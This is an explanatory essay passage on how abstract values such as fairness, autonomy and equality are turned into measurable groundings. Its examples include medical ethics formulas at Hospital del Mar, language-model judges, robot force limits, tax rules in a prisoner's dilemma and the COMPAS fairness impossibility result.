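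One of the two tasks is a version of the high-rise fire. In the other, a car must reach its destination (*achievement*) while respecting pedestrians (*safety*) and avoiding bumpy ground (*comfort*). The table gives coherence on comparisons the researchers held back from the original data. The 2025 method learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas the rival algorithm also makes queries while it learns.

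| Value | New method | 2025 method | Rival algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 0.967 | 0.860 | 0.863 |
| Proximity | 0.951 | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Achievement | 0.886 | 0.775 | 0.884 |
| Safety | 0.883 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Comfort | 0.748 | 0.628 | 0.649 |

The new method does best on every value, though its lead on achievement is very small. The agents were again simulated, and all the agents in a task shared one grounding written by the designers and differed only in their weights. A coherence of 1 was therefore possible in principle, and the quarter of the comfort comparisons that the new method missed were its own errors. With real people, a score of 0.748 could mean either that the algorithm had learned badly or that people disagreed about comfort.

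People would also have to answer a great many questions. The published settings for the fire task imply 400 rounds, in each of which 11 of the 15 agents compare 300 pairs of trajectories. That averages 88,000 pairs per agent, or about 240 hours of work at ten seconds a pair. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications will need fewer questions.

### What people's judgements look like

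None of these three studies learned the meaning of a value word from what people said about that value, although other researchers have derived formulas from user studies in healthcare. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what such data might look like. Its dataset contains 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. Tags show whether each recommendation promotes, violates or doesn't affect each of four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's interests, the avoidance of harm, and justice.

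Eight physicians then tagged the cases again, with two or three working independently on each case. On average, two physicians gave the same tag 59% of the time. Most disagreements (83%) were about whether a recommendation affected a value at all, so outright contradictions were rare. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention medicine as an example of a field with near-agreement on what values mean, yet no single set of tags could match all of these physicians closely.

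The disagreement also affects estimates of importance. Chandak and colleagues infer a decision-maker's weights from its choices using

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_v w_v\, \Delta_v,$$

where $p$ is how often it picks the first recommendation, $w_v$ is the weight of value $v$, and $\Delta_v$ is the difference between the two recommendations' tags for that value, counted as 1, 0 or −1. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the tags as the grounding.

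The calculation was applied to the choices of twelve language models, then repeated with the physicians' new tags. The choices stayed the same, but the top-ranked value changed for six of the twelve models, and only two kept the same order for all four values. The list of models closest to a panel of physicians changed less. Moderate disagreement about meaning was therefore enough to change which value seemed to rank first for half of the models.

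### Language models as judges

A language model has already learned from large amounts of text how people use words such as "autonomy". A designer can therefore describe a case to the model and ask whether the case respects the patient's autonomy, without listing features, collecting thousands of comparisons or training a new network.

Developers also use such verdicts to train other models. With a *rubric-based reward*, a grading model checks a response against a list of criteria, such as "mentions the risks of the treatment", and a program turns the results into a reward. The list resembles the bottom level of a value taxonomy, except that a language model decides whether each criterion holds.

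This makes the grounding much more flexible. In the neighbourhood help scheme, two counters couldn't register a favour that members arranged by phone. A language model could detect it if someone later wrote "thanks for carrying the sofa" in the group chat. It could also recognise that a member who asked for a lot of help just after breaking a leg wasn't taking advantage of anyone, even if no designer had thought of that case.

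The accuracy of the verdicts depends on the question. Chandak and colleagues had a language model mark which values each sentence of a medical explanation discussed, and human reviewers found its marks justified in about 86% of 1,119 sentences. But deciding whether a sentence is about autonomy is easier than deciding whether a treatment promotes autonomy. The reviewers were also checking the model's marks, which usually produces more agreement than marking the sentences independently.

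The construction of the 50 dilemmas is a harder test. A language model wrote the draft cases and revised them using feedback from a rubric. The value tags then had to pass an automatic check, and a language model reviewed how clearly each case involved its values. Physicians then rejected 60 of the 110 cases they saw and changed the tags in 36% of the remaining 50. Some of those changes may have followed from edits to the cases, but the correction rate is still high. When the writing model had to act on all the rubric feedback, it removed the clinical details that made a case specific, so Chandak and colleagues made the feedback optional.

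Different models can also interpret the same rule differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models judge whether responses complied with the rules of a constitution, a written list of principles for how an AI system should behave. The models' verdicts differed for many of the 56 rules. Some models tended to read a given rule broadly and others narrowly, and these tendencies changed from rule to rule. A designer who picks one of these models as the judge is therefore also picking a grounding for the rules, probably without knowing what that grounding is.

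A single model's consistency can hide disagreement among people. Chandak and colleagues put each dilemma to each of the twelve models ten times. In 82% of the cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. The 25 physicians on the panel were far more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither recommendation won more than 70% of their votes. The models were no less consistent on the cases that split the physicians. The study tested recommendations, not verdicts about a value word, and newer models may behave differently. But if a model judged value words with the same consistency, its answers would not show which verdicts reasonable people would dispute.

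*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives a legal example of this problem. The outcome of an American insurance case depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked a language model about the word's ordinary meaning. But "landscaping" can refer to changing how the ground looks or to looking after natural features, and the parties disagreed about what it covered. The paper criticises the model's answer for presenting one reading as a fact about language, which hides the others.

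Value words are at least as open to interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) asks what developers have told a model when they tell it to be "just". It quotes the researchers behind Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges responses against written principles. They concede that a very general principle "simply leaves the interpretation" to the AI system, and that this interpretation will probably vary with language and era.

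Designers can narrow the range of readings. In the study of the 56 rules, adding guidance on interpretation to the prompt made the five judges disagree less. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that rules of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it, because they too use general words that need interpreting. Adding more guidance also brings designers closer to writing the grounding themselves.

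Using a language model means giving up a definition that people can inspect. A reader can check a formula and notice, for example, that the printed rule for balanced give and take rewards the wrong members. The firefighter network is much harder to read, but it is fixed, so a tester can run it on thousands of cases and know that it will give the same scores tomorrow. A language model has the advantage of giving reasons that people can argue with. But its reasons for one verdict don't determine how it judges the next case, and when the provider replaces the model with a new version, the meaning of "fair" may change even though nobody has edited the rule.

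For many uses, combining a language model with a fixed formula seems better than relying on either alone. The help scheme could have a language model answer narrow questions, such as whether a message thanks someone for help, and keep a fixed formula for what counts as balanced. Members could then argue about the formula and check the model's answers against the messages. This works only where somebody can write the formula. For a word such as "dignity", the choice may be between a language model's judgement and no automatic check.

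## Who decides what a value word will measure?

A team has to choose whose judgements to learn a grounding from, or who will write one by hand. In Osman and d'Inverno's approach, stakeholders agree on the ideas that a value covers, and engineers write the properties that a program will check. Who counts as a stakeholder depends on the setting. The company that builds a care robot might define the robot's values alone, an elected board of medical staff might define a hospital's, and the users of an app might vote. Osman and d'Inverno leave open how a group should choose among such arrangements.

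Engineers are well placed to write the properties because they know what data a system records and can state a rule exactly. But people can agree to an idea without agreeing to the formula for it. The single parents who used uHelp wanted balanced give and take, but the published formula, probably by mistake, rewards members who mostly take. Users who see only the label can't notice a mistake like that.

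### A human team in control

*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper, argues that people, not software, should decide what value words mean. A human team turns each value into goals and programs them into the agents. The agents may then negotiate norms with one another, but they can't alter the goals. The paper concedes that it would be technically feasible to let agents work out the groundings themselves, but the designers would keep less control over the system. This might also affect who is legally accountable for it.

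The paper raises two further objections to training agents on behaviour that people have labelled as ethical or unethical. The goal behind each example stays implicit, and even the designer may not know what it is. An action can also promote one value while demoting another, which makes it hard to label.

Unusually, the proposal lets each agent receive its own version of a value. Suppose an intensive care ward and a palliative care ward each have an agent that manages beds. One agent could measure a patient's benefit by expected survival and the other by comfort. The wards can keep their own definitions, but because they share a building, their agents still have to agree on a rule for the last free bed. Either agent can block the rule if it needs both to consent, while the larger ward wins if each agent gets one vote per patient in its ward. The paper acknowledges that the result depends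 on how the negotiation works and how much power each agent has. Whoever designs the negotiation therefore has some of the authority that the separate definitions seemed to give the wards.

In this proposal, "human control" means control by the designers, and patients have no part in choosing the goals. According to the paper, that choice is likely to be the most controversial decision of all, which seems a good reason to ask who should be on the design team.

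### Three doctors and four principles

At Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, researchers tried sharing this decision with doctors. To help staff and patients plan care near the end of life, the hospital uses a five-level scale of treatment intensity, from no limits on treatment to comfort care only. In *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues proposed software that would also show doctors which values a treatment promotes or demotes. The main values are four standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice.

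Doctors began by recording cases. In one, a doctor inserted a catheter in the abdomen of a 73-year-old patient with less than six months to live, to make the patient more comfortable. The doctors who recorded the case judged that this promoted autonomy and beneficence and demoted non-maleficence and justice. They also marked it as good for pain control and quality of life and bad for cost efficiency. A grounding of these value words would have to produce similar judgments for cases that nobody has judged yet.

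Over several months in 2023 and 2024, the researchers held long discussions with three of the hospital's doctors to find such a grounding. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, describe what came out of them. Beneficence and non-maleficence depend on what a treatment does to the patient:

$$\mathrm{align}(a, \langle C, C' \rangle, V) = G_V\Big(\sum_i g^i_V(c_i, c'_i)\Big).$$

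$C$ and $C'$ are the patient's condition before and after treatment $a$. Each $c_i$ is one criterion, such as frailty or discomfort. The function $g^i_V$ determines how much a change in that criterion matters for the value $V$, and $G_V$ turns the sum into a score.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call these clear equations for two of the four principles, but that overstates their clarity. The discussions produced a list of 13 criteria but left $g$ and $G$ undecided, and most of the equations' meaning depends on them. The paper suggests one simple possibility: subtract the new level of each criterion from the old one and add up the results. If discomfort falls from high (3) to low (1) while frailty rises from low (1) to moderate (2), the score is 2 − 1 = 1, so the treatment did more good than harm.

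This version gives beneficence and non-maleficence the same score for every treatment, although medical ethics distinguishes them because one operation can both help and harm a patient. It also weights each outcome by the range of answers on the form. Relief from emotional distress can add at most 1, because the form offers only "yes" and "no". The ability to shop, cook and manage money is scored from 0 to 8, so a change there could count eight times as much. It would also count in the wrong direction, since a higher number is better on that scale. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that someone has to design and normalise the ranges. Whoever does so decides how many points of independence count as much as an end to distress.

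Autonomy works differently, because a treatment can violate it whatever the consequences. The doctors identified three norms. Staff must inform patients about the implications of having or refusing a treatment, unless they prefer not to know. Staff must respect patients' wishes about treatment. And nobody may coerce or persuade a patient to accept or reject one. The proposed score is a weighted sum,

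$$\sum_{n} w_n\, \mathrm{sat}(a, n),$$

where $\mathrm{sat}(a, n)$ is 1 if treatment $a$ respects norm $n$ and 0 if it doesn't.

One of the norms seems to be missing from the data. The three variables meant to represent the norms record whether the patient understood the staff's instructions, received information about the treatments, and decided without pressure. None records whether the staff did what the patient wanted. A patient who understands everything, freely refuses an operation and gets it anyway scores 1 on all three, the highest possible score for autonomy. The patient's medical team also supplies the answers, so the people who might have violated the patient's autonomy report whether they did.

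The discussions produced no norms for justice, although Osman and d'Inverno mention that the three doctors consulted in their medical case ranked it as the most important of the four principles at their hospital. To tell whether a treatment is just, a program has to compare it with what similar patients received, and the criteria describe only one patient.

### Asking ten professionals

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concluded that relying on people to supply definitions "is not always reliable". The discussions took months and captured the views of only three doctors. The researchers also expect professionals to find it easier to judge a concrete case than to define a principle, which is the usual reason for learning values from judgements.

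They therefore designed a study that other hospitals could repeat. Five professionals would each review 15 real cases and pick out those in which values might conflict. By varying the relevant details of these cases, the researchers would create about 150 artificial ones. Ten doctors and nurses would then work through them in two phases:

- In the first phase, each participant gets 15 cases, including the diagnosis, and predicts how a given treatment would change the patient's condition.
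- In the second, each gets 45 different cases, with a colleague's prediction but no diagnosis. For each principle, the participant answers "promoted", "demoted", "not affected" or "don't know". Three people judge each case.

The two phases usefully separate a medical question, what the treatment will do, from an ethical one, whether that outcome promotes a value. But the researchers and doctors suspect that the diagnosis makes no difference to the ethical question once the other criteria are known. The study can't test this properly, because the participants don't see the diagnosis when they judge the values. Showing it to half of them would be a simple test.

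An algorithm then searches for a formula that predicts the answers. It combines the variables and whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, and looks for

$$f^* = \arg\max_f \big(\mathrm{Aff}(f) - \lambda\, \mathrm{Comp}(f)\big).$$

$\mathrm{Aff}$ measures how well the formula fits the answers, for instance by its average error. $\mathrm{Comp}$ counts the formula's arithmetic operations, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each operation. People could read the resulting formula, so it would largely address the position paper's objection that learning from examples hides the goal.

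As printed, the search has a trivial solution, because the list of variables that a formula may contain includes the participant's own answer. A formula that just returns that answer makes no errors and needs no arithmetic, so no other formula can beat it. This is presumably a mistake, and removing the answer from the list fixes it.

The penalty $\lambda$ is a more lasting problem, because the researchers have to choose it and their choice can change what a value means. Suppose the professionals think that a 0 on any of the three autonomy variables, $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$, demotes autonomy. Half of their cases have no 0, and the rest have exactly one, with the 0s spread evenly over the variables. The formula $2 n_1 n_2 n_3 - 1$ reproduces every verdict, with 1 for "promoted" and −1 for "demoted", and uses four operations. The formula $n_1$ uses no operations and has an average error of 0.83.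 If $\lambda$ is above about 0.21, the search selects $n_1$, and autonomy then means only that the patient understood the instructions, which no doctor would have chosen as the definition. The choice of variable would also be arbitrary, because $n_2$ and $n_3$ would do equally well.

The operations available to the search also affect what a value word will measure. An obvious way to distinguish beneficence from non-maleficence is to count only improvements for beneficence and only deteriorations for non-maleficence. This is easy to write with a maximum, such as $\max(c_i - c'_i, 0)$, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave maximum and minimum for later to keep the search small. Without them, any criterion with more than two levels would need a longer expression, which the penalty discourages.

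Ten participants are better than three, but one formula for all ten may not describe any of them well. The physicians who tagged cases for Chandak and colleagues often disagreed about which values a recommendation affected. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest that researchers could also fit a formula to one person, a department or a whole hospital. Whoever chooses among these is also deciding whose view counts.

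The paper reports no results, such as a formula, an error rate or a measure of how far the participants agreed. CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, an official summary of the wider EU project, covers the period up to March 2025. It mentions initial data collection and focus groups, and lists the assessment of the proposed solutions as future work.

### From a score to a protocol

A learning algorithm followed. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*, start from cases that clinicians have labelled with a score for each value. A regression then estimates the score that a treatment $a$ can be expected to have for a patient in state $s$:

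$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{align}(S, A, S', v) \mid S = s, A = a\big].$$

Here $S'$ is the patient's state after the treatment, which nobody knows in advance. If a treatment has a 70% chance of an outcome that scores 1 for beneficence and a 30% chance of one that scores −1, its expected score is 0.4.

The algorithm removes a treatment if another is better on at least one value and at least as good on the rest. It doesn't rank the four principles, and it lets the user choose among the remaining treatments. The example below uses invented scores for two of the values.

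| Treatment | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 |

C drops out because B is better on both values. The user then picks A or B, and the algorithm creates a protocol by making that treatment obligatory for every patient in the same state.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state that such a protocol will "by construction" be aligned with all the bioethical values. That is true only in the weak sense that no alternative is better on every value. If the user picks A, the protocol obliges doctors to act against their patients' autonomy. Leaving the choice to a person is sensible, but who that person is matters a great deal, because the protocol binds doctors and patients who had no part in choosing it. The paper reports no experiment and leaves the effects on the hospital's own protocols to future work.

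VALAWAI, the EU project behind this work, has also built a demonstration tool that isn't meant for clinical use. Its *Patient Treatment UI* shows the doctor a bar between −1 and 1 for each of the four principles, including justice. VALAWAI's *C2*, a list of software components, describes the justice score as belonging to a specific treatment of a specific patient. According to the earlier paper, however, justice can't be assessed from one patient alone. The project may have since found a way to do this, but the four matching bars don't show the doctor that one principle was much harder to define than the others.

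### The patients who were not asked

Everyone who helped define the principles was a medical professional or a researcher. Even the values that the first paper labels "patient values", pain control and quality of life, came from the doctors. VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols* names medical professionals as the tool's users. Patients help choose the intensity of their own treatment, but they have no say in what the software will count as respecting their autonomy.

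The medical profession has a reasonable claim to define these words. Doctors have seen many patients and know what treatments do to them, and the four principles come from a long debate in medical ethics. Some patients near the end of life are also too ill to take part in a study, though former patients, relatives or patients' associations could take part instead. The profession's claim is strong for frailty, where experience makes people better judges, but weaker for autonomy, which partly protects patients from doctors who think they know best.

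A patient who looked at the three autonomy variables would quite likely ask, without needing any mathematics, why none of them covers the patient's wishes. Osman and d'Inverno expect stakeholders to review what an AI system has learned about their values and to approve or reject it. That review is valuable, but it comes late. If nobody recorded whether the staff followed the patient's wishes, no algorithm can learn that this matters, and reviewers can only send the researchers back to collect new data. The people affected should therefore see the list of features before the study starts.

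Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, who study measurement in computing, describe how systems rely on assumptions to turn concepts that nobody can observe directly, such as fairness, into numbers. Jacobs calls this a hidden form of governance because the assumptions look like technical details but settle questions such as which systems count as fair. The hospital's form fits this description. Its definition of autonomy leaves out patients' wishes, though nobody voted on that and probably nobody intended it. Software built on those three variables would apply the omission to every patient.

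### Regulators and standards bodies

Governments sometimes choose a measurement openly. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the *four-fifths rule* in their hiring guidelines. An employer calculates the share of applicants it selects from each racial, ethnic or sex group and divides each share by the highest one. The agencies generally regard a result below 0.8 as evidence of *adverse impact*, which means that a procedure disadvantages a group even if it looks neutral. If a company hires 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the result for women is 0.76, and the company may have to show that the needs of the job justify its procedure.

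The advantage of an official rule like this is that everyone can read it, so employers can check their figures in advance and critics can identify specific problems. One problem is that the rule compares success rates and ignores failure rates. If 98% of men and 80% of women pass a test, the ratio is 0.82, which is above the threshold, even though women fail ten times as often. The guidelines partly allow for such problems by letting agencies also consider statistical significance.

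The rule's history also shows that authority to define a term differs from authority over how the definition is used. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law on adverse impact, also known as disparate impact. The order did not change how the ratio is calculated or the civil rights statute under which workers could sue over such effects, but it made federal agencies less likely to act on a ratio of 0.76.

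For robots that work beside people, much of the authority lies with standards bodies, whose members are largely technical experts. ISO/TS 15066, a specification from 2016, grounds part of "safety" in how hard a robot may press against each part of the body. The limit is 65 newtons for the face and 140 for the chest, and a brief impact on the chest may reach twice that. A speed limit follows from the force limit $F$:

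$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1},$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $m_H$ and $m_R$ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. The specification gives the chest a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg. For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg, $\mu$ is 8 kg, so the robot may hit someone's chest at up to $280 / \sqrt{8 \times 25{,}000}$, or about 0.63 metres per second.

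Few factory workers could derive such a limit, and most would probably be glad that specialists did. But the limits depend on whom the specialists measured. The specification also sets pressure limits, based on a University of Mainz study of when pressure became painful for 100 healthy adults. That group makes sense for a robot that will work with healthy adults in a factory. A hospital that wants to use the same robot around frail patients would have to set lower limits itself or find someone with the authority to do so.

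## What happens when one value has rival groundings?

Specialists can agree on force limits for robots because they mostly agree on which injuries to prevent. With words such as "equality" and "fairness", people can measure the same facts correctly and still reach opposite verdicts, because they ground the word differently.

### Four kinds of equality in one game

Sierra and colleagues show this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two players, here called Ana and Ben. In each round, each player gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other gains nothing. The state of the world is their accumulated totals, and Ana judges each round by how it changes those totals.

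Ana could use any of four formulas for "equality". In a simplified notation, $g$ and $g'$ are the gap between the two totals before and after the round, as a share of the larger total. Ana's growth $r$ is her gain in the round as a share of her new total, and Ben's growth $q$ is defined the same way.

| Definition | What Ana prefers | Score for a round |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | A smaller gap | $g - g'$ |
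| Cautious equality | A smaller gap, but only if she gains no less | $(1 - g')\,r$ |
| Conditional gain | More for herself, but only if equality is no lower | $(r - q)/2$ |
| Pure gain | More for herself, whatever the gap | $r$ |

There are also three tax rules to compare: no tax, a flat tax, and a progressive tax. The flat tax takes a third of every gain. The progressive tax takes nothing from a gain of 3, but takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9.

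Suppose both players start from zero and cooperate in the first round, and only Ben defects in the second. Without a tax, each player has 6 after the first round. After the second, Ana still has 6 and Ben has 15, so the gap rises from 0 to 9/15 and the strict score is −0.6. The flat tax shrinks all the totals by a third, which leaves the gap and the score unchanged. Under the progressive tax, the totals go from 3 each to 3 for Ana and 7 for Ben, and the strict score is −4/7, or −0.571. The cautious score is 0 under all three rules, because the formula multiplies by Ana's growth, which is zero.

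The definitions differ even more if Ana is the one who defects in the second round.

| Definition | Only Ben defects: no tax or flat tax | Only Ben defects: progressive tax | Only Ana defects: no tax or flat tax | Only Ana defects: progressive tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | −0.600 | −0.571 | −0.600 | −0.571 |
| Cautious equality | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.245 |
| Conditional gain | −0.300 | −0.286 | 0.300 | 0.286 |
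| Pure gain | 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.571 |

When Ana exploits Ben, strict equality gives the round its worst score and the other three definitions give it a positive one. The progressive tax comes out ahead under strict equality, and barely ahead under cautious equality, but behind under the other two. (The conditional formula also fails to match its description. Ana is supposed to prefer a higher gain only if equality is no lower, yet she gets 0.3 for a round that opens a large gap.)

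Sierra and colleagues compared the tax rules over longer games by sampling 20,000 games of ten rounds and calculating each rule's degree of alignment with each kind of equality. Players chose their moves at random, except those marked in the table as always making the same move.

| Definition | Ana always cooperates | Ben always cooperates | Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | Progressive tax best | Progressive tax best | Progressive tax best |
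| Cautious equality | All tie | All tie | Progressive tax best |
| Conditional gain | All tie | All tie | Progressive tax best |
| Pure gain | No tax best, progressive tax worst | All tie | Flat tax worst, others tie |

If Ana always cooperates, the best rule for a strict egalitarian is therefore the worst for someone who cares only about gain. When both players choose at random, the paper reports a tie under every definition, on the grounds that this society is already egalitarian. This is surprising for strict equality, because ten random rounds usually leave one player ahead, and the progressive tax narrows that lead.

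Two pure-gain rankings separate a flat tax from no tax. All four formulas depend only on ratios, so the two rules can't differ if both players start from zero. These rankings probably reflect a different starting point or chance in the sampling.

### Fairness in risk scores

A higher-stakes dispute concerns COMPAS, software made by the company Northpointe and used in American courts to score defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica studied scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants.

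Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, describes what each side measured. One side found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. Among defendants who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to be labeled low-risk. Northpointe replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

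Both sides were right about their own figures. Northpointe's measure matters to a judge who has to interpret a label. ProPublica's matters to a defendant who won't reoffend and could still be detained as dangerous. Chouldechova proved that the two can't both be equal across groups in a case like this, using an identity that holds for any tool and any group:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1 - \text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1 - \text{FNR}).$$

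The *base rate* $p$ is the share of the group that reoffends. The *precision* PPV is the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend, and the *miss rate* FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk. The *false positive rate* FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high risk.

The identity follows from counting. The tool correctly labels a share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group as high risk. Its precision determines the ratio of false alarms to correct high-risk labels, which is one to four if the precision is 0.8. Dividing the false alarms, as a share of the group, by the share of people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

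A tool could have a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people whose base rates differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk labels among them | 400 | 160 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| High-risk labels among them | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as one in group B, though the tool is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders. Chouldechova shows how this affects sentences. If a high-risk label adds a year, harmless people in group A will serve an average of 1.8 months more than those in group B.

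The court could bring group A's false positive rate down to 5% while keeping the precision at 0.8, but the tool would then miss 80% of the reoffenders in that group. Or it could raise group B's rate to 20% by labelling another 120 harmless people as high risk, but half of the high-risk labels in that group would then be wrong.

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups, this difference alone would make its false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was closer to 2 because its miss rate was lower for Black defendants.

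Critics of ProPublica have argued that false positive rates are the wrong thing to compare. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the rate depends on who else is in the group. If the police arrested another 500 people from group A who were plainly harmless, and the tool labelled them all low risk, the group's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 10%. The 100 people wrongly labelled high risk would be no better off. Making predictions less accurate for one group can also lower its rate, but the court then detains some people who are "simply unlucky" rather than the riskiest.

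*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical reply, adds that ProPublica itself divided the ten scores into "low risk" and "high risk" to calculate its rates. But Chouldechova found that a large difference in error rates remained at a higher cutoff that some critics preferred.

These are good reasons not to make equal false positive rates a target, but they don't show that precision is the only measure that matters. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) uses another, comparing how many people in each group got a high-risk label with how many reoffended. By this measure too, COMPAS was harsher on Black defendants.

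### How much the conflict matters in practice

The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate or the tool makes no mistakes, but a court can't count on either. It also eases if people accept small differences. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study of 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several fairness measures at once.

Chouldechova's identity shows how this can happen. With Broward County's base rates, a precision of 65% and a miss rate of 35% in both groups would force false positive rates of 36% and 22%, which is a gap of 14 points. A tool could spread this out instead:

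| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 68% | 62% |
| Miss rate | 37% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 27% |

No gap here is larger than six points. Whether that counts as fair depends on how large a difference people will tolerate, which is another part of the grounding that the data can't determine.

The base rates may also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to obey the law partly in response to how the tool will classify them. It proves that precision and error rates can both be equal across groups, even if the groups face different costs and the tool has different information about them. By Chouldechova's identity, people's behaviour must then make the base rates equal, unless the tool is perfect. This is encouraging for long-term policy, but it doesn't help a judge who has to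 decide about bail before behaviour has changed.

Other combinations of measures are harder to reconcile. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of three popular criteria conflict: equal rates of high-risk labels, equal error rates, and *calibration*, which means a given score implies the same risk in every group. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites a related result about accuracy. If a court had to label the same share of people high-risk in groups A and B, it would get at least 15% of the labels wrong in one of them, even if it knew exactly who would reoffend.

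### Why rivals persist

More careful definitions would remove some rival groundings. But in 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that they would not settle disputes over concepts such as democracy, art and social justice, which he called *essentially contested*. People use these words to praise an achievement that has several parts, and they can reasonably disagree about how much each part contributes. What counts as the achievement can also change with circumstances, and each side knows that others dispute its use of the word.

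Gallie imagined a bowling championship awarded to the team that plays best rather than the one that wins most often. Supporters of a fast team and of an accurate team would each call their own side the true champions, and they could argue sensibly for years. They would still be disagreeing about the same thing, because they all admire the same game.

A related distinction is between a *concept* and its *conceptions*. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls observed that people with different views of justice can still agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between people and strike a proper balance between competing claims. This shared idea is the concept of justice. A conception of justice also specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

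In the COMPAS dispute, for example, nobody defended treating people worse because of their race. One side took equal treatment to mean that a label should be equally reliable for everyone, while the other took it to mean that harmless people should run the same risk of a wrong label. More data from Broward County wouldn't settle which conception is better.

But not every rival grounding is a conception of the value. Pure gain, for example, can't be a conception of equality, because its formula leaves out Ben's total. Sierra and colleagues introduce their formulas by saying that people mean different things by equality and also value it differently, and the formulas mix these two differences. Someone who uses the pure-gain formula probably understands what equality is but doesn't care about it, so their view belongs in the weights of a value system.

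*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) proposes an automatic way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. The method compares the written reasoning of several AI agents that have judged the same case. If they reason alike but reach different conclusions, they probably interpret the case the same way and weigh the values differently. If their reasoning also differs, the disagreement may be about interpretation.

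The method also identifies cases where agents agree for different reasons, which a simple vote would not reveal. But similar wording is weak evidence of a shared meaning. Two agents could both write that a tool "must treat groups equally" while one means equal precision and the other means equal error rates.

### A grounding for each context

If people disagree because they are in different situations, the simplest remedy is to give each situation its own grounding, as Osman and d'Inverno do for the single parents and the older people who use uHelp. Similarly, in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, gender equality at work could mean equal pay and equal chances of promotion for equal work, while at home it could mean an even division of chores. Someone can accept both groundings without contradiction.

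Problems arise when contexts overlap. *CAVA*, by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, handles some of these cases by letting specific contexts override general ones. For example, a smart garden sprinkler normally prioritizes watering the garden over saving water. A second context, which applies when it rains, records that the garden will get wet anyway and removes that priority. The rain context takes precedence because it has all the conditions of the default context plus an extra one.

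This works only if one context is more specific than the other. Suppose a designer adds a heatwave context that favours watering and a drought context that favours saving water. During a hot drought, both apply and neither is more specific. The framework doesn't allow this combination, so the designer has to rewrite the conditions and decide which concern takes priority.

Separating contexts also doesn't help when people disagree within the same context. ProPublica and Northpointe, for example, were judging the same defendants in the same county.

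### One grounding for everyone

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take the opposite approach and learn a single grounding for a whole society. They assume a near-consensus on what values mean, which implies that some shared grounding has a coherence close to 1. If the assumption is false, a better algorithm won't help, because the low score results from disagreement about meaning.

A small example shows how low the limit can be. Three members of a help scheme rank three ways of sharing the work by fairness.

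| Member | Fairest | Second | Least fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Equal tasks | Equal hours | In proportion to free time |
| Ben | Equal hours | In proportion to free time | Equal tasks |
| Carla | In proportion to free time | Equal tasks | Equal hours |

Two of the three members rank equal tasks above equal hours, two rank equal hours above free time, and two rank free time above equal tasks, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. A grounding that gives each option a different score can't reproduce this cycle, because scores put the options in order.

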